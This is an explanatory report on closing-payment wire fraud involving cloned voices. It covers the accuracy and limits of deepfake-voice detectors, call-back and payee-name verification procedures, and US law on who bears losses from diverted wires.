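Developers train the system on clips labelled real or fake. If p is a clip's score, the penalty is −log p for a fake clip and −log(1 − p) for a real one. A fake that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 gets 2.3. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the total penalty.

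According to King, the best detectors mainly pick up tiny flaws in the sound wave. A new generator may leave different flaws, and King considers this the hardest problem in the field.

### Two kinds of error

Detectors, like listeners, miss some synthetic voices and raise false alarms about some real ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a voice reduces misses but increases false alarms. To compare detectors with a single number, researchers use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. The listener in the earlier example, who caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 40% of real voices, had an equal error rate of 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

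A detector with a low equal error rate can still miss many fakes. In the Microsoft study *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on most of ASVspoof 5, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. The detector's equal error rate was 3.8%, but it missed 33.8% of the fakes when they set the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms. With different training data, the same design had a slightly worse equal error rate, 4.4%, but missed only 28.4% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate. A bank that wanted few false alarms would prefer the second version.

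### Why a voice is not a fingerprint

Speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to a particular person, rather than whether it was cloned. The system stores a numerical representation of a known recording, compares a new recording with it and produces a similarity score. This method can be very accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard test.

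Some researchers argue that nobody has shown that a voice is a unique and stable imprint. The same person sounds different when tired, ill, stressed or older. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels changed measurably between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap. Even the numbers that software extracts to represent a speaker partly reflect the words spoken and the recording conditions. A high match score is therefore evidence about who spoke, and its strength depends on how many other people would score about as well.

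Early claims about the accuracy of "voiceprints" were overconfident. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta reported 99.65% accuracy at identifying people by comparing printed images of their speech. In a later study under conditions closer to police work, examiners wrongly matched about 6% of the recordings and wrongly ruled out about 13%.

A good clone is designed to match the real speaker's voice, and Yang and colleagues point out that a close match doesn't prove that the person spoke the words. A system that checks only whether a caller sounds like the loan officer might accept the clone, so it also needs a synthetic-speech detector. The voice comparison itself requires an earlier recording of the loan officer, which a home buyer is unlikely to have.

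### Testing generators one at a time

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested each detector against each generator separately. The abstract mentions 17 generators and eight detectors, but the method and results sections list 15 generators, which makes 120 pairings.

The researchers started with 8.56 hours of audiobook recordings by 39 speakers. Six of the generators were text-to-speech systems that read the transcripts aloud, and three of those could clone the original speaker. The other nine were vocoders, which rebuilt the real recordings from their acoustic features. They then measured how well each detector separated one generator's output from the original recordings. This table gives the equal error rates for four of the detectors.

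| Speech tested | XLSR-SLS | XLSR-Conformer | XLSR-AASIST | RawBMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, a standard mixed test | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| MelGAN (vocoder) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 35.2% |
| Grad-TTS (text-to-speech) | 44.3% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 23.1% |
| Matcha-TTS (text-to-speech) | 48.4% | 49.9% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| YourTTS (cloning) | 5.5% | 15.5% | 28.6% | 34.2% |
| MaskGCT (cloning) | 24.9% | 41.9% | 45.2% | 65.2% |

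Equal error rates ranged from 0.57% at best, for the detector XLSR-SLS on MelGAN, to 71.25% at worst, for the detector RawBMamba on FireRedTTS-1S, a newer cloning system. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to score fakes as more genuine than real recordings.

All four detectors score well on the mixed test, but those scores hide how differently they fail on individual speech generators. XLSR-SLS was nearly useless on speech from Grad-TTS, which XLSR-Conformer detected easily. XLSR-SLS's error averages about 31% across the four text-to-speech and cloning systems in the table, but it isn't close to 31% on any of them. A buyer of detection software who saw only an average wouldn't know that a thief's choice of generator could matter more than the quality of the clone.

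All eight detectors performed poorly on the newer cloning systems. The lowest equal error rate was 24.94% on MaskGCT and 30.86% on FireRedTTS-1S.

But these results reflect old training data more than the limits of detection. All eight detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of fakes that predates the newer generators. *VoiceWukong* (2024) had found the same weakness a year earlier. The best of its 12 detectors had an equal error rate of 13.5% on a broad English test, compared with 0.82% on the detector's original test.

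### How much detectors improved in 2026

The clearest sign of progress comes from the *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, a ranking of detectors by Podonos, a company that evaluates synthetic voices. The test has 2,262 real and 2,262 synthetic clips, and only Podonos knows which are which. In June 2026, four of 16 systems were more than 95% accurate. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that 13 of 28 were by the end of October.

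The top two systems, both called ARCAS, each made three errors in 4,524 clips. They flagged about 0.1% of the real voices and missed almost none of the fakes. Selvarajan and his co-authors work for Neural Defend, which makes ARCAS. The company ran the models itself and sent the answers to Podonos for scoring.

Some other commercial products did much worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, while Reality Defender flagged as fake 53.7% of the real clips it accepted for analysis. Most of the freely downloadable detectors performed close to chance, including some trained on newer data than ASVspoof 2019, and one labelled every clip fake.

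ARCAS's score is impressive, but the test only loosely resembles a closing call. The clips are in English and last 4.8 seconds on average. The real clips are read speech from three public collections, which developers could also have used for training. The synthetic clips come from about 25 generators. Podonos keeps the full list secret, but it includes popular products such as ElevenLabs, which detector companies can use to make their own training examples. The benchmark is therefore a good test of detection on current generators, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones.

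Other results have a similar limitation. *Teffic-Audio* had an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 public test sets, but its training data included the official training portions of some of those sets. The detector in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the generators used in training, but did worse on eight text-to-speech systems that weren't used in training.

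### What a phone line does to the evidence

Phone networks compress speech and discard some of the detail that detectors use. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the effect on a deliberately simple detector. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression didn't match its training data.

Compression affects better detectors less. Selvarajan and colleagues report that ARCAS was at least 99.69% accurate in each of the 12 compression and telephone conditions in ASVspoof 5, though this was the company's own test. Podonos has also made telephone versions of its clips, but there were no published results by the October release.

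The most realistic evidence comes from staged calls. Delgado and colleagues had 80 people around the world phone call-centre agents and act out honest and fraudulent conversations, using ten speech-generation tools for the fakes. The researchers kept these calls out of the training data. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, their preferred detector caught between 76% and 88% of the fakes, depending on how the caller fed the speech into the phone.

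Detectors did much better when trained on synthetic speech that had passed through real phone calls. This training mattered more than size. A detector with about one ninetieth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the preferred one did slightly better in one of the two conditions. These results are from September 2025, so newer detectors may do better, but ARCAS's score on clean clips can't replace a test like this.

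Phone technology may also change in ways that cause false alarms. King expects that internet calls may start to use neural-network compression, which is similar to the components that generate synthetic speech. Real voices would then carry some of the traces that detectors look for.

### A million calls

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if clones are rare. In this illustrative example, 100 of a million calls use a cloned voice. The detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of the real voices. Several commercial products in the October ranking wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of real voices.

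| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real voice | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 212 is correct. A detector that caught every clone and flagged 0.1% of real voices, roughly matching ARCAS on the Podonos clips, would still raise about 1,000 false alerts along with the 100 correct ones.

Checking fewer, riskier calls helps more. Suppose a group of title companies checks only the 10,000 calls in which someone changes wire instructions, and 100 of those callers use a clone. The first detector would raise 293 alerts, of which 95, or about a third, would be correct. A detector that matched the weaker of Microsoft's phone results would raise 175 alerts, 76 of them correct, but it would miss 24 clones.

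Some alerts would correctly identify a synthetic voice when there is no fraud. King mentions people who use a synthetic copy of their own voice because illness is taking away their speech, and call-centre workers who use software to change their accent. A detector would also miss fraud by a human impostor, because it raises no alert when it correctly recognises a human voice.

### Where a detector could sit

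| Location | Voices it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone network | Callers on ordinary phone calls | Calls through separate apps, and which calls concern a payment |
| Buyer's handset | Anyone who phones the buyer | Calls the buyer takes on another device |
| Title company | Anyone who phones its staff | An impostor's call to the buyer |
| Bank | Customers who phone the bank | The false call that persuaded a real customer to pay |

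In the VanDoeselaar case, a detector at the title company or the bank would have had nothing to analyse, because neither was on the call. Only a detector on the phone network or Brian's handset could have checked the caller's voice. A bank's detector is better suited to catching a thief who calls the bank using a clone of a customer's voice to take over an account.

A title company could use a detector to protect its staff from callers posing as a seller, a lender with new payoff instructions, or the head of the firm. The company can match the call to a closing file, and a saved recording would give investigators the evidence that the VanDoeselaar case lacks.

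Detectors on live calls also have to reach a result before the conversation ends. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most systems are designed for complete recordings. Microsoft's study came closer to live use by making decisions after two to 15 seconds of speech. The smaller ARCAS model takes 89 milliseconds per clip on its maker's hardware, so speed need not be an obstacle, though a phone may be slower.

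Privacy law makes it harder to run a detector in some places than in others. US federal law generally lets a participant record a call, but states such as California and Florida generally require everyone's consent. A title company or bank can announce the recording at the start of the call. A phone company isn't a participant, and federal law restricts how it may monitor its customers' conversations, so it would probably need their permission. A handset could analyse the sound without storing or sending it, which is better for privacy, but the consent rules might still apply.

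Speaker verification raises another issue because it stores a representation of a person's voice. Illinois requires many private companies to get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint", though it exempts many financial firms. Federal identity-theft law lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data", wording that Yang and colleagues criticise. A detector that keeps only a score for each call would hold much less personal information.

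An alert should pause a payment and trigger another check, but it shouldn't cancel the payment by itself. In the title-company example, two out of three alerts would be wrong, and a buyer whose genuine wire is blocked could miss the closing date, while a call-back may take only a few minutes. The absence of an alert shouldn't be enough to release a payment, either, since the caller may be a human impostor or a clone the detector missed.

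A company that already calls back to confirm every change to wire instructions would gain little from running a detector on calls requesting those changes. The detector would be more useful on calls that don't yet mention an account number, such as one from the "owner" about a confidential deal.

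## Call-backs and payee checks: verifying a wire instruction

A buyer can check a wire instruction without judging whether the caller's voice is real. She hangs up, finds the title company's number in a source the caller didn't supply, and calls it. If the instruction was false, the real escrow officer will tell her.

A criminal can imitate both the voice and the displayed number on an incoming call. A call-back tests whether the person confirming the instruction controls a particular telephone line. To defeat it, a criminal would have to take over the line or find someone at the other end willing to lie, and better cloning software doesn't help with either.

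A call-back connects the payer to whoever owns the number on file, and in seller impersonation that number may be the impostor's own, whether or not AI is involved. A call-back therefore protects a payment only if someone has already established the payee's identity, which is the purpose of the identity checks on sellers.

### The procedure from first meeting to receipt

The most detailed public version is the *Outgoing Wire Preparation Checklist* from ALTA (2019). Title company staff use it to record where the instructions came from, how they verified them and who confirmed that the money arrived. The FBI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cover the buyer's side. Combined, with a few practical details added, their advice gives a procedure that a buyer, an escrow officer or a lender can follow:

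1. Exchange phone numbers at the start, in person if possible. Otherwise each party looks up the others independently, for example through a bar association or business directory, as the title insurer CATIC (2025) suggests. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, on a page it has since archived, advises buyers to choose two trusted people and write down their main numbers.
2. Agree how the wire instructions will arrive. The title company also tells the buyer the exact name on its escrow account.
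3. Treat every change as false until someone has checked it. In property sales, the FBI often sees requests to switch from a check to a wire, or from one account to another. First instructions need the same check.
4. Make the call, using a number from step 1. If someone phones to confirm the instructions, hang up and call back.
5. Compare the details. The payee reads out the bank, account number and account name while the payer follows along on the written instructions. If the payer reads them out instead, a distracted employee can simply agree.
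6. Have a second person approve the wire. The ALTA form has separate signatures for the employee who creates it and the one who authorises it. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* also suggests requiring two people to sign off on transfers.
7. Call again to confirm receipt. Attorneys’ Title Fund Services' *ALTA Outgoing Wire Preparation Checklist* (2019) recommends doing so within four to eight hours, which leaves most of FinCEN's 72-hour window for stopping a stolen payment.

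ALTA waives the call-back only when the payee delivers or amends the instructions in person. Instructions that come by post, fax or email, or through an agent, lawyer or lender, require a call-back.

Title insurers are particularly firm that staff and buyers shouldn't rely on incoming calls to verify a wire instruction. CATIC tells offices not to rely on "receiving" a confirming call, and Old Republic Title's *Wire Fraud Prevention Plan* (2021) tells buyers to let the caller know they are hanging up to verify the information. Fidelity National Financial's *NAW Disbursement Checklist* (2023) requires staff to confirm that they didn't rely on such calls. When staff make the outgoing call, the checklist has them ask for someone who can discuss the property at a given address before they explain who they are and why they are calling. A genuine office can look up the file, but someone answering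 a fraudulent line may not know which payment the call is about.

The source of the phone number matters as much as the call. ALTA accepts a number from the original order or contract, a secure portal or an internet search. A search is the weakest of these because criminals build imitation websites. A number on a contract from weeks earlier is better, provided an honest party supplied it.

To guard against cloned voices, the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises people to hang up, look up the organisation's contact details and call it themselves. It also advises listening closely to the caller's tone and choice of words, but the listening experiments give little reason to rely on that.

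### What each check stops and misses

"Yes" in this table means that the check should expose the fraud if people carry it out properly.

| Check | Hacked mailbox | Cloned incoming call | Phone number taken from the false email | Hijacked phone line | Deceived or corrupt staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Code word | Yes, if never emailed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
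| Secure portal | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Account-ownership check | If the names differ | If the names differ | If the names differ | If the names differ | Partly |
| Payee-name check | If the names differ | If the names differ | If the names differ | If the names differ | Partly |
| Small test payment | Only with a call-back | Only with a call-back | No | No | No |
| Dual approval | Partly | Partly | If the second person checks its source | No | Partly |
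| Paying in person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A criminal who obtains a duplicate of someone's SIM card can receive call-backs to that person's mobile number. A second trusted contact on a different line reduces this risk, and an office switchboard is harder to take over than one employee's mobile. Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) reports that French operators have tightened the issuing of SIM cards and made phone numbers harder to fake. Fraudsters there now have to call from ordinary mobile numbers, which are easier to recognise as suspicious.

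The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that buyers agree on a code phrase with their trusted contacts. Cloning a voice or hijacking a phone line won't give a scammer the phrase, but hacking a mailbox will if anyone has emailed it. The person asking for the money has to say the phrase first, because a flustered buyer who says it first gives it away.

A secure portal is a website where the title company posts its wire instructions behind a login. ALTA now advises firms never to send instructions by email and always to use a portal. A criminal who hacks a mailbox then won't find the genuine instructions there, but can still email the buyer a link to a fake portal. First American's *Wire Fraud Protection Guide* calls its own portal and account-validation tools "an added layer of protection" and still tells buyers to verify the instructions by phone.

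In an account-ownership check, a company asks a commercial service whether an account belongs to the named person or business. FF News describes one such service, which Bank of America offers to companies for use before wiring money. A title company could use this kind of service to check the account where a seller wants the proceeds sent.

A small test payment mainly catches typing mistakes, because a thief who receives $10 will confirm that it arrived. The test helps detect fraud only when the real payee confirms receipt over an independent line, and that call provides most of the protection.

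The protection dual approval gives depends on what the second person checks. Bright and Hoffman, in an article for the Arizona Real Estate Investors Association, describe a process for mortgage payoffs in which the first employee phones a trusted number and records who confirmed the instructions and when. A second signer then verifies the same items, including the routing number (which identifies the bank), the account number and the loan number. A second signer who only reads the first employee's note will mistake a call to the wrong number for a proper check. The ALTA form records where the phone number came from, so the second signer can reject one copied from an email.

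Dual approval also makes theft harder for a dishonest employee. ALTA describes a woman at a title company in McAllen, Texas, who confessed in 2024 to taking part in a fraud that used false payoff statements, deeds and emails. The company lost more than $350,000. A colleague could have found the discrepancy by requesting the payoff figures directly from the lenders, but two dishonest employees working together could defeat dual approval.

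### How a bank compares names

A payee-name check happens in the payer's banking app or at the branch before the money leaves. In the European version, which Kirchmann describes in *Verification of Payee*, the payer enters a name and account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with its records and replies, and the payer then decides whether to go ahead. The reply comes within five seconds, according to the consultancy RedCompass Labs.

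Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible answers:

- Match: the names agree.
- Close match: they differ slightly, and the payer sees the name on the account.
- No match: they differ too much.
- Verification not possible: the bank couldn't make the comparison.

The Polish bank PKO Bank Polski counts differences in punctuation, word order or an abbreviation such as "GmbH" as a close match, according to its *Safer euro payments* (2026). Kirchmann reports that the industry has no common rule for handling typing errors or variations in company names, so other banks may use different criteria.

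One simple way to compare names is to count the characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Suppose a bank treats 100% similarity between the names as a match and 85% or more as a close match. A buyer paying an invented firm, Fernbrook Title, types "Fernbrok Title". She has left out one of 15 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 93% and she gets a close match.

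### The trouble with escrow accounts

Now suppose she spells the firm's name correctly, but the account is called "Fernbrook Title Escrow Trust Account". The bank's version is 36 characters long, and she didn't type 21 of them, so the similarity is only 42% and the genuine account produces "no match". A better program would ignore generic words such as "escrow" and "account", but the buyer can't know which program the receiving bank uses. Some payment systems also cut long names short, which causes another problem.

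Escrow money also belongs to people other than the account holder. A buyer who thinks they are paying the seller may enter the seller's name and get a mismatch. Some firms use virtual accounts, which give each client or transaction a separate number within one main account. Kirchmann warns that the bank may check only the main account, so payments collected on behalf of others can produce false mismatches.

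A misleading match is more dangerous. The check compares the name on the account with the name the payer typed, but the bank doesn't know whom the buyer should be paying. If a fraudulent email names a money mule as the firm's "escrow agent" and the buyer copies that name, the bank will correctly report a match. The buyer is unlikely to find the name odd, since she may never have heard of the real title company before this purchase.

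The payee check works best when the buyer types the account name she received at the start, not the one in the latest message. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes the fraud the check is suited to stopping, in which the criminal keeps the familiar payee's name and replaces only the account number.

### Britain, the EU and the United States in 2026

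Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, is now routine. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that more than 320 organisations offer it, that it covers over 99% of transfers through the Faster Payments system, and that banks complete more than two million checks a day. Those figures don't include CHAPS, a separate system for large payments that often carries buyers' money.

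Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer the payee check free of charge for ordinary and instant transfers in euros. The check does not always cover international transfers or payments in other currencies, according to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, France's payment-security watchdog. A French buyer who wires dollars to a Florida title company may therefore get no payee check.

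The United States has no general requirement of this kind for private wires. Federal Reserve Financial Services offers banks a tool called Payee Name Verification and is running a pilot that lets banks check receiving accounts before an instant payment. RedCompass Labs explains that Payee Name Verification searches the account's payment history without checking with the receiving bank who owns the account. A mule account opened for a single theft could have no history to search.

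ALTA's advice to ask the bank to confirm all the account information before sending money is sensible but hard for an American buyer to follow, because what the bank can confirm depends on which tools it has bought.

### Have name checks reduced fraud?

The best evidence comes from Britain. According to RedCompass Labs, UK Finance's 2026 report found that Confirmation of Payee name checks and on-screen warnings had pushed "malicious redirection" fraud to a record low. In this kind of fraud, someone tricks a payer into using the wrong account, much as in a diverted closing wire. The effect of the name check is hard to separate from that of the warnings or the rule on reimbursing victims that took effect in October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assesses the reimbursement rules and the publication of banks' fraud figures, but not the name check.

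The Netherlands introduced name checks before the EU required them. IBS Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that the checks contributed to a sharp fall in fraud and payment errors within three years.

The European fraud totals for 2025 are almost no guide to whether the name check works, because it was compulsory for only the last 12 weeks of the year. The 2026 figures will be a much better test. In France, transfer fraud rose by 37% in 2025, to €485 million, and the value of fraud by diversion, the French category closest to a redirected wire, rose by 62%. In Ireland, payment fraud of all kinds rose by 27%, to €179 million, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

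Name checks may also do little against the most common manipulation fraud in France, in which a caller poses as the victim's bank. A caller who has already persuaded someone to move money can explain away a mismatch. Since May 2026, French banks have shared a national list of accounts they suspect of involvement in fraud, which could identify a mule's account even when the name matches.

A February 2026 survey in Latvia found that 68% of respondents had noticed the new check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That is about a third of all respondents, though many of these cases probably involved typing mistakes rather than fraud.

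A mismatch warning is less useful when genuine payments often trigger it. In Luxembourg, early results were 60% matches, 19% close matches and 14% mismatches, while 7% could not be checked, according to *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector*, from the country's banking association, ABBL. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports a similar start in France, with 80% full or partial matches in the first month.

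The Irish central bank estimates that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. At Luxembourg's mismatch rate, 10,000 such payments would include 1,400 mismatches and one fraud. The comparison is rough because the Irish estimate covers several kinds of payment, but it shows why Kirchmann worries that people will learn to ignore the warnings. Banks generally let the payer decide whether to proceed. Most mismatches are innocent, but for a down payment, a mismatch is always worth a phone call.

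### Why people skip the checks

There are few good figures on how often people make call-backs, and the available surveys mostly measure awareness. AARP reports that in a 2023 CertifID survey of 1,500 buyers and sellers, 52% said they had been unaware or only somewhat aware of wire fraud before closing. In CertifID's 2024 report, which the National Association of Realtors cites, 71% of consumers thought someone else was responsible for teaching them about wire fraud.

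Both numbers come from a company that sells fraud protection. In the 2023 survey, nearly one respondent in 20 reported having money stolen during the transaction, a rate that is hard to believe. If it were true of all buyers, the roughly four million American home sales a year would produce about 200,000 victims, compared with the 2,284 that the FBI counted in 2022. Many victims never file a complaint, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Victims may have been more willing to answer the survey, which could also distort the awareness figures.

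A New Jersey couple who lost money to wire fraud in 2017 told AARP that nobody had warned them about it. Their agent had left her firm's warning form out of the contract papers. The only instruction they received was to expect an email with the wire details a few days before closing, and the false email matched that description. The husband now thinks agents and lawyers should give every client a one-page form telling them not to send money to anyone without first calling a particular number.

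Buyers often don't meet their title agent until the closing, so the first step of the procedure requires a special visit or some research. When the deadline arrives, a buyer who hasn't started the check may mistake an incoming call for it, as happened in Michigan.

Professionals have more practice but still make mistakes. First American cites an ALTA survey in which 46% of title agents reported a wire fraud attempt per month. The firm that fell for three false payoff instructions in one summer had verification procedures.

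Insurers try to check that agencies follow their own rules. *Wire Transfer Procedures Questionnaire* (2025), from the title insurer Essent, asks agencies what they do about changed instructions, how they train staff and when they last tested compliance. This is useful, but an agency may describe its written procedure rather than the one its staff follow when they are busy. A better test would be to check a sample of closed files for the name of the person called, the time of the call and the source of the number.

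### Cost and delay

Call-backs are cheap compared with the losses from fraud. The FBI last counted property-related business email compromise separately in 2022, when it put losses at $446.1 million, or about $110 for each of four million home sales. If each closing needs four ten-minute calls by an employee who costs $40 an hour, the calls cost about $27. They would pay for themselves by preventing a quarter of the losses. This estimate is rough because banks recover some stolen money and many victims never report their losses. It also leaves out the hardship to buyers who lose their savings.

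Verifying a wire instruction by phone can delay the wire. The escrow officer may be in another closing when the buyer calls, and the bank's afternoon cutoff for wires may pass before the officer is free. Scheduling the wire a day or two early leaves time to call again, provided that someone confirms receipt the day the money is sent.

Checks don't require wire instructions, but they are slower. CertifID's *Incoming and Outgoing Funds Transfer Policy* (2020), a template for title companies, warns that some deposits can take up to ten days to clear fully. A firm that pays out before a deposit clears risks a loss like Sun Title's. For most buyers, a wire with a proper call-back is the better choice.

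### A $300,000 closing

In this invented sale, the buyer has paid a $6,000 deposit and is borrowing $240,000. She owes another $62,000, including $8,000 in closing costs. The title company will pay $150,000 to the seller's old lender, $18,000 for the agents and the seller's other costs, and $132,000 to the seller.

The week she signs the contract, the buyer visits the title company. The escrow officer gives her a card with two office numbers and the exact name of the escrow account, and they agree on a code phrase. She also meets her loan officer that week and writes down his direct line.

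Four days before closing, the title company posts its wire instructions on its portal. The buyer phones the number on the card, and the escrow officer reads out the account details, which match those on the portal. That evening the buyer gets an email from the loan officer's real account, which a criminal has hacked. It says that the escrow account is under audit and gives a different account. A few minutes later, a caller who sounds just like the loan officer asks whether she has seen the message.

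She says she will call him back, hangs up and dials his direct line. He knows nothing about an audit. She also phones the title company, which warns the lender and the seller that someone is watching the sale. The next morning she wires $62,000 to the original account, and that afternoon she calls to make sure it has arrived.

Before sending the $240,000, the lender calls the title company to check its wire instructions, using a phone number from the lender's own records of earlier loans. The seller gives his instructions in person, and the title company uses an account-ownership service to confirm that the account is his. If he later emails a new account number, the company calls him before changing anything.

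The account number on the mortgage payoff statement doesn't match the one on the title company's list of verified lender accounts. The employee preparing the wire finds the lender's phone number in an earlier file and calls, but the payoff department has closed for the day. The colleague who must approve the wire refuses to sign because nobody has confirmed the new account.

First American's *When There's Millions At Stake, It's All Down To The Wire* recommends paying by check when a firm can't verify the details independently. Here the company can also wait until morning. At 6% interest, another day on the old mortgage costs about $25.

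## United States law: who bears the loss

A thief who diverts a closing payment owes the victim the money, but victims rarely find the thief. In one hypothetical case, a buyer is paying cash for a house. An email gives her a false account number, a caller who sounds like her escrow officer confirms it, and she wires $300,000 to a money mule. She can try to recover the money from her own bank, from the beneficiary's bank or from the people who handled the closing.

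If a buyer is tricked into wiring money to a thief, American law gives her little recourse against either the sending or the receiving bank, because she ordered the payment herself. Her best claim is usually against an agent, lawyer or title company whose carelessness helped the thief, though a court may reduce what she recovers because she didn't call to check the payment instructions.

### The buyer's own bank

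Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most wires. Every state has adopted this model law with small variations. It calls a customer's instruction to the bank a "payment order". New York's version of section 202, published by the New York State Senate as *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, treats an order as authorised if the person named as its sender authorised it. The buyer was wrong about who owned the account, but she authorised the order because she chose the amount, gave the account number and told the bank to send the money. The bank can therefore keep the $300,000 it took from her account, however good the clone was.

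The answer can change if the thief deceives the bank instead, by phoning it in the buyer's cloned voice and ordering the wire himself. That order is unauthorised, and Article 4A divides the risk in stages:

1. The bank can still charge the customer if they had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.
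2. A judge decides what was reasonable. The judge considers the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual orders, what she asked for, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If she refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in a record to be bound by one she preferred, the law treats her choice as reasonable.
3. Section 203 gives the customer another way out. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, she must prove that the thief was not someone she had entrusted with payments, and did not get in through her systems or use information from a source she controlled. Her own fault is irrelevant. If the thief found her password in her mailbox, she loses even if she had protected it well.
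4. If the bank can't keep the payment, section 204 requires a refund with interest, as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* sets out.

New York changed its definition of a security procedure on June 3, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* now lists "sounds", "biometrics" and "callback procedures" among the methods that a bank and customer may agree on. It also provides that requiring an order to come from a known phone number or email address is not a security procedure by itself, so a bank that trusted caller ID alone would not have one. Matching the caller's voice would qualify, but a customer could argue that it is no longer commercially reasonable, since a good clone is designed to pass it.

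A bank can't remove these protections in its terms and conditions. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, updated in November 2026, requires customers to accept responsibility for requests in their name, "whether or not authorized", but only as far as the law permits. Sections 202 and 204 forbid most agreements that would take away the customer's right to a refund.

None of this helps someone who was tricked into ordering the payment. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a Texas man's claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while his family trusts lost nearly $4 million to a romance scam, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

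### New York v. Citibank and federal consumer law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a 1978 federal consumer law, protects consumers more than Article 4A does. According to Payments Dive, it limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $500 or less if she reports them within 60 days. But it excludes transfers that banks make over wire services not designed mainly for consumers. Courts long interpreted this as excluding the entire wire transfer, and Katten, a law firm, cites examples from New York in 2009 and Florida in 2022.

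New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is challenging that reading in a case that accuses Citibank of failing to protect customers from online fraud. She argues that a wire ordered online consists of several transfers. First, the customer's electronic instruction leads to a debit from the customer's account, and then the banks move the money between themselves. On this view, only the transfer between banks is excluded.

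In January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken agreed and let the claim proceed. He reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect consumers from frauds involving technology they might not understand, and that banks were better able to bear the risk, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025).

Citibank argues that a wire is a single transaction from start to finish. Every consumer wire begins with a debit from the consumer's account, so if the law covered that debit, the exclusion would have almost no effect. Orrick (2025), another law firm, reports that the bank also warned of a "sea change" for the industry and argued that existing rules already protect consumers adequately.

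Both readings are plausible. The exclusion refers to transfers made by financial institutions, which supports New York's reading, but courts and regulators have treated consumer wires as outside the law for decades. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal. At the argument on April 6, 2026, the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank (Perera, 2026, *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*). The case was still undecided a month later (Cozen O'Connor, 2026, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire*), and the court does not appear to have ruled since. Courts elsewhere are divided, and some in California have rejected New York's theory.

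A victory for New York would probably not help the buyer who wired $300,000. The act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without her authority, and she initiated this one. PYMNTS's *Judge Rules New York Lawsuit Against Citibank Can Proceed* reports that James described the 2025 ruling as covering unauthorised wires from consumer accounts. A victory could help a customer whose account a thief had taken over. It wouldn't help a title company in either situation, because the act protects only consumers.

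### When the name and account number don't match

Section 207 of Article 4A lets the beneficiary's bank rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. The bank "need not determine" whether they match, even though it let the mule open the account and could have seen that a payment addressed to a title company was going to somebody else.

The official comments, printed with D.C. Council's *Misdescription of beneficiary*, explain this with an example much like a diverted closing payment. A thief posing as an investor named Doe asks a mutual fund to wire Doe's money to an account that actually belongs to Roe. Roe's bank processes the payment by number and doesn't notice that the account isn't Doe's. The drafters wanted banks to be able to handle payments this way automatically, because having people read every order would be slow, expensive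 and prone to error. They also thought it fair for the fund to bear the loss, since it had dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

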